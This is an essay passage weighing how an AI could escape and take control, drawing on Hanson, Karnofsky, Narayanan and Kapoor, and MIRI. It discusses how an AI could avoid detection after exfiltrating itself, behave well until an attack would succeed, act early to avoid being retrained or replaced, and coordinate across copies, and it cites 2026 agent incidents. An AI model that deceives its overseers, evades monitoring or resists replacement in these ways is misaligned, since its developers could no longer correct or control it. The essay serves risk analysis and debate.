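If release doesn't immediately bring money and computers, people have some time to change passwords, freeze accounts and stop servers. This delay helps only if they notice and respond before the AI gets something they can't take back. If an AI can set itself up on outside hardware in six weeks and its developer takes two months to discover that it got out, the delay doesn't help. In the break-ins of 2026, developers often took weeks or months to find out.

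A long delay helps much less if the AI is hard to notice. Suppose an AI needs 26 weeks to become secure. If there is a 10% chance each week that somebody discovers what it is doing, it has about a 6% chance of staying undiscovered for all 26 weeks. If it can reduce the weekly chance to 1%, its chance of staying undiscovered rises to 77%.

The simplest way for an AI to avoid discovery is to do nothing wrong. In *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, expects a superintelligent AI to give its developers no cause for concern until it is confident that an attack would succeed. The institute also warns against assuming that governments would have time to respond. Before any attack, satisfied operators might keep giving the AI more access and bigger budgets, so it would gain resources without doing anything a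 monitor could flag.

Karnofsky compares this to a civil war. Rebels mostly avoid hopeless attacks on the government, then start fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together. There may be warning signs, but the government may not be able to act on them in time.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem. Developers already test for it, and they have some advantages over the AI, such as being able to examine its internal workings and use other AIs to check it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that extending trust gradually will filter out bad systems. It should certainly filter out reckless ones, but an AI patient enough to behave well whenever the stakes are low would pass every stage, leaving the tests for deception as almost the only protection against it.

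Waiting is risky for the AI too. Its developer may retrain it or replace it with a newer model before it is ready, and the newer model may not share its aims. An AI that expects to be replaced within a year has a reason to act early, when it is weaker and easier to catch. If there are many copies, one may also give the others away. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents of AIs causing trouble, but he doesn't expect the world to stop using AI because of them.

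Many such incidents happened in 2026. Hanson had predicted visible signs of trouble, and Karnofsky had predicted that they wouldn't make people give up AI. Both have been right so far. Companies investigated the incidents, improved their monitoring and kept selling agents. But an AI waiting for an opportunity would probably have given less warning than these agents did.

If all the steps depend on the same ability, an AI that has taken the first step is much more likely to manage the second, so its developer should treat a minor break-in as evidence of a wider danger. A developer who believes the steps are unrelated would only fix the flaw that allowed the break-in.

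### One escaped AI and millions of employed ones

Hanson's argument is strongest against a single escaped AI. It would be competing with people and companies that had their own AIs, and defenders would have only one opponent to find. An escaped AI would be better off in a world with very few AIs. Karnofsky thinks that situation could be even more dangerous in many ways, because the AI could copy itself with little competition for server space. If he is right, the spread of commercial AI makes any one escape less dangerous.

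Millions of deployed agents, each with modest access, can together reach far more money and information than an escaped AI could easily collect. This access becomes dangerous if the agents act together, or if the same fault affects them all at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider a case like this, in which an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device misbehaves and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They think such concentration of power is a bigger problem than AI accidents, and it is one reason they favour decentralisation. The market may still become concentrated. A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* notes that most software markets end up with three to five major products, and expects one AI to get at least 40% of the market and possibly 80%.

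Copies of one model are likely to succeed or fail together. If 100 AIs attempt the five steps, and each has an independent 50% chance at every step, there is about a 96% chance that at least one completes them all. If the AIs are instead copies of one model that is equally likely to be capable or weak, the chance is only about 50%, because nearly every copy of a weak model fails. Shared ability therefore makes a single release far more dangerous, but it also means that a long series of releases won't necessarily end badly.

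It is less clear whether agents working for different customers would ever act together. Hanson thinks a coalition of AIs would have the same trouble as a human conspiracy, because a first seizure of property is hard to coordinate and the coalition's members could be the next victims. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among companies and governments would not help if their AIs have more in common with each other than with people. The attack on Hugging Face showed that hundreds of agents can organise themselves within days. But the same company had given them all the same kind of exercise, so the attack is little evidence of what agents from rival companies with unrelated jobs would do.

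AIs could also gain resources gradually, without conspiring. Hanson expects their share of the world's wealth to grow if they are more patient or productive than people, or better protected from theft. They might also collect agency rents, the benefits managers can take for themselves when owners can't see exactly what the managers are doing. An AI could do the same if its owner couldn't follow its work.

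Hanson says that research on agency rents does not support the idea that this problem gets worse as AIs become more intelligent than their owners. This is only mildly reassuring, because the research is about people, and the gap in intelligence between a manager and a shareholder is small compared with the gap that worries his critics.

Hanson accepts that people could end up living comfortably in a civilisation they no longer run. Owners could withdraw the AIs' access at first, but a company that did so alone would lose business to its competitors.
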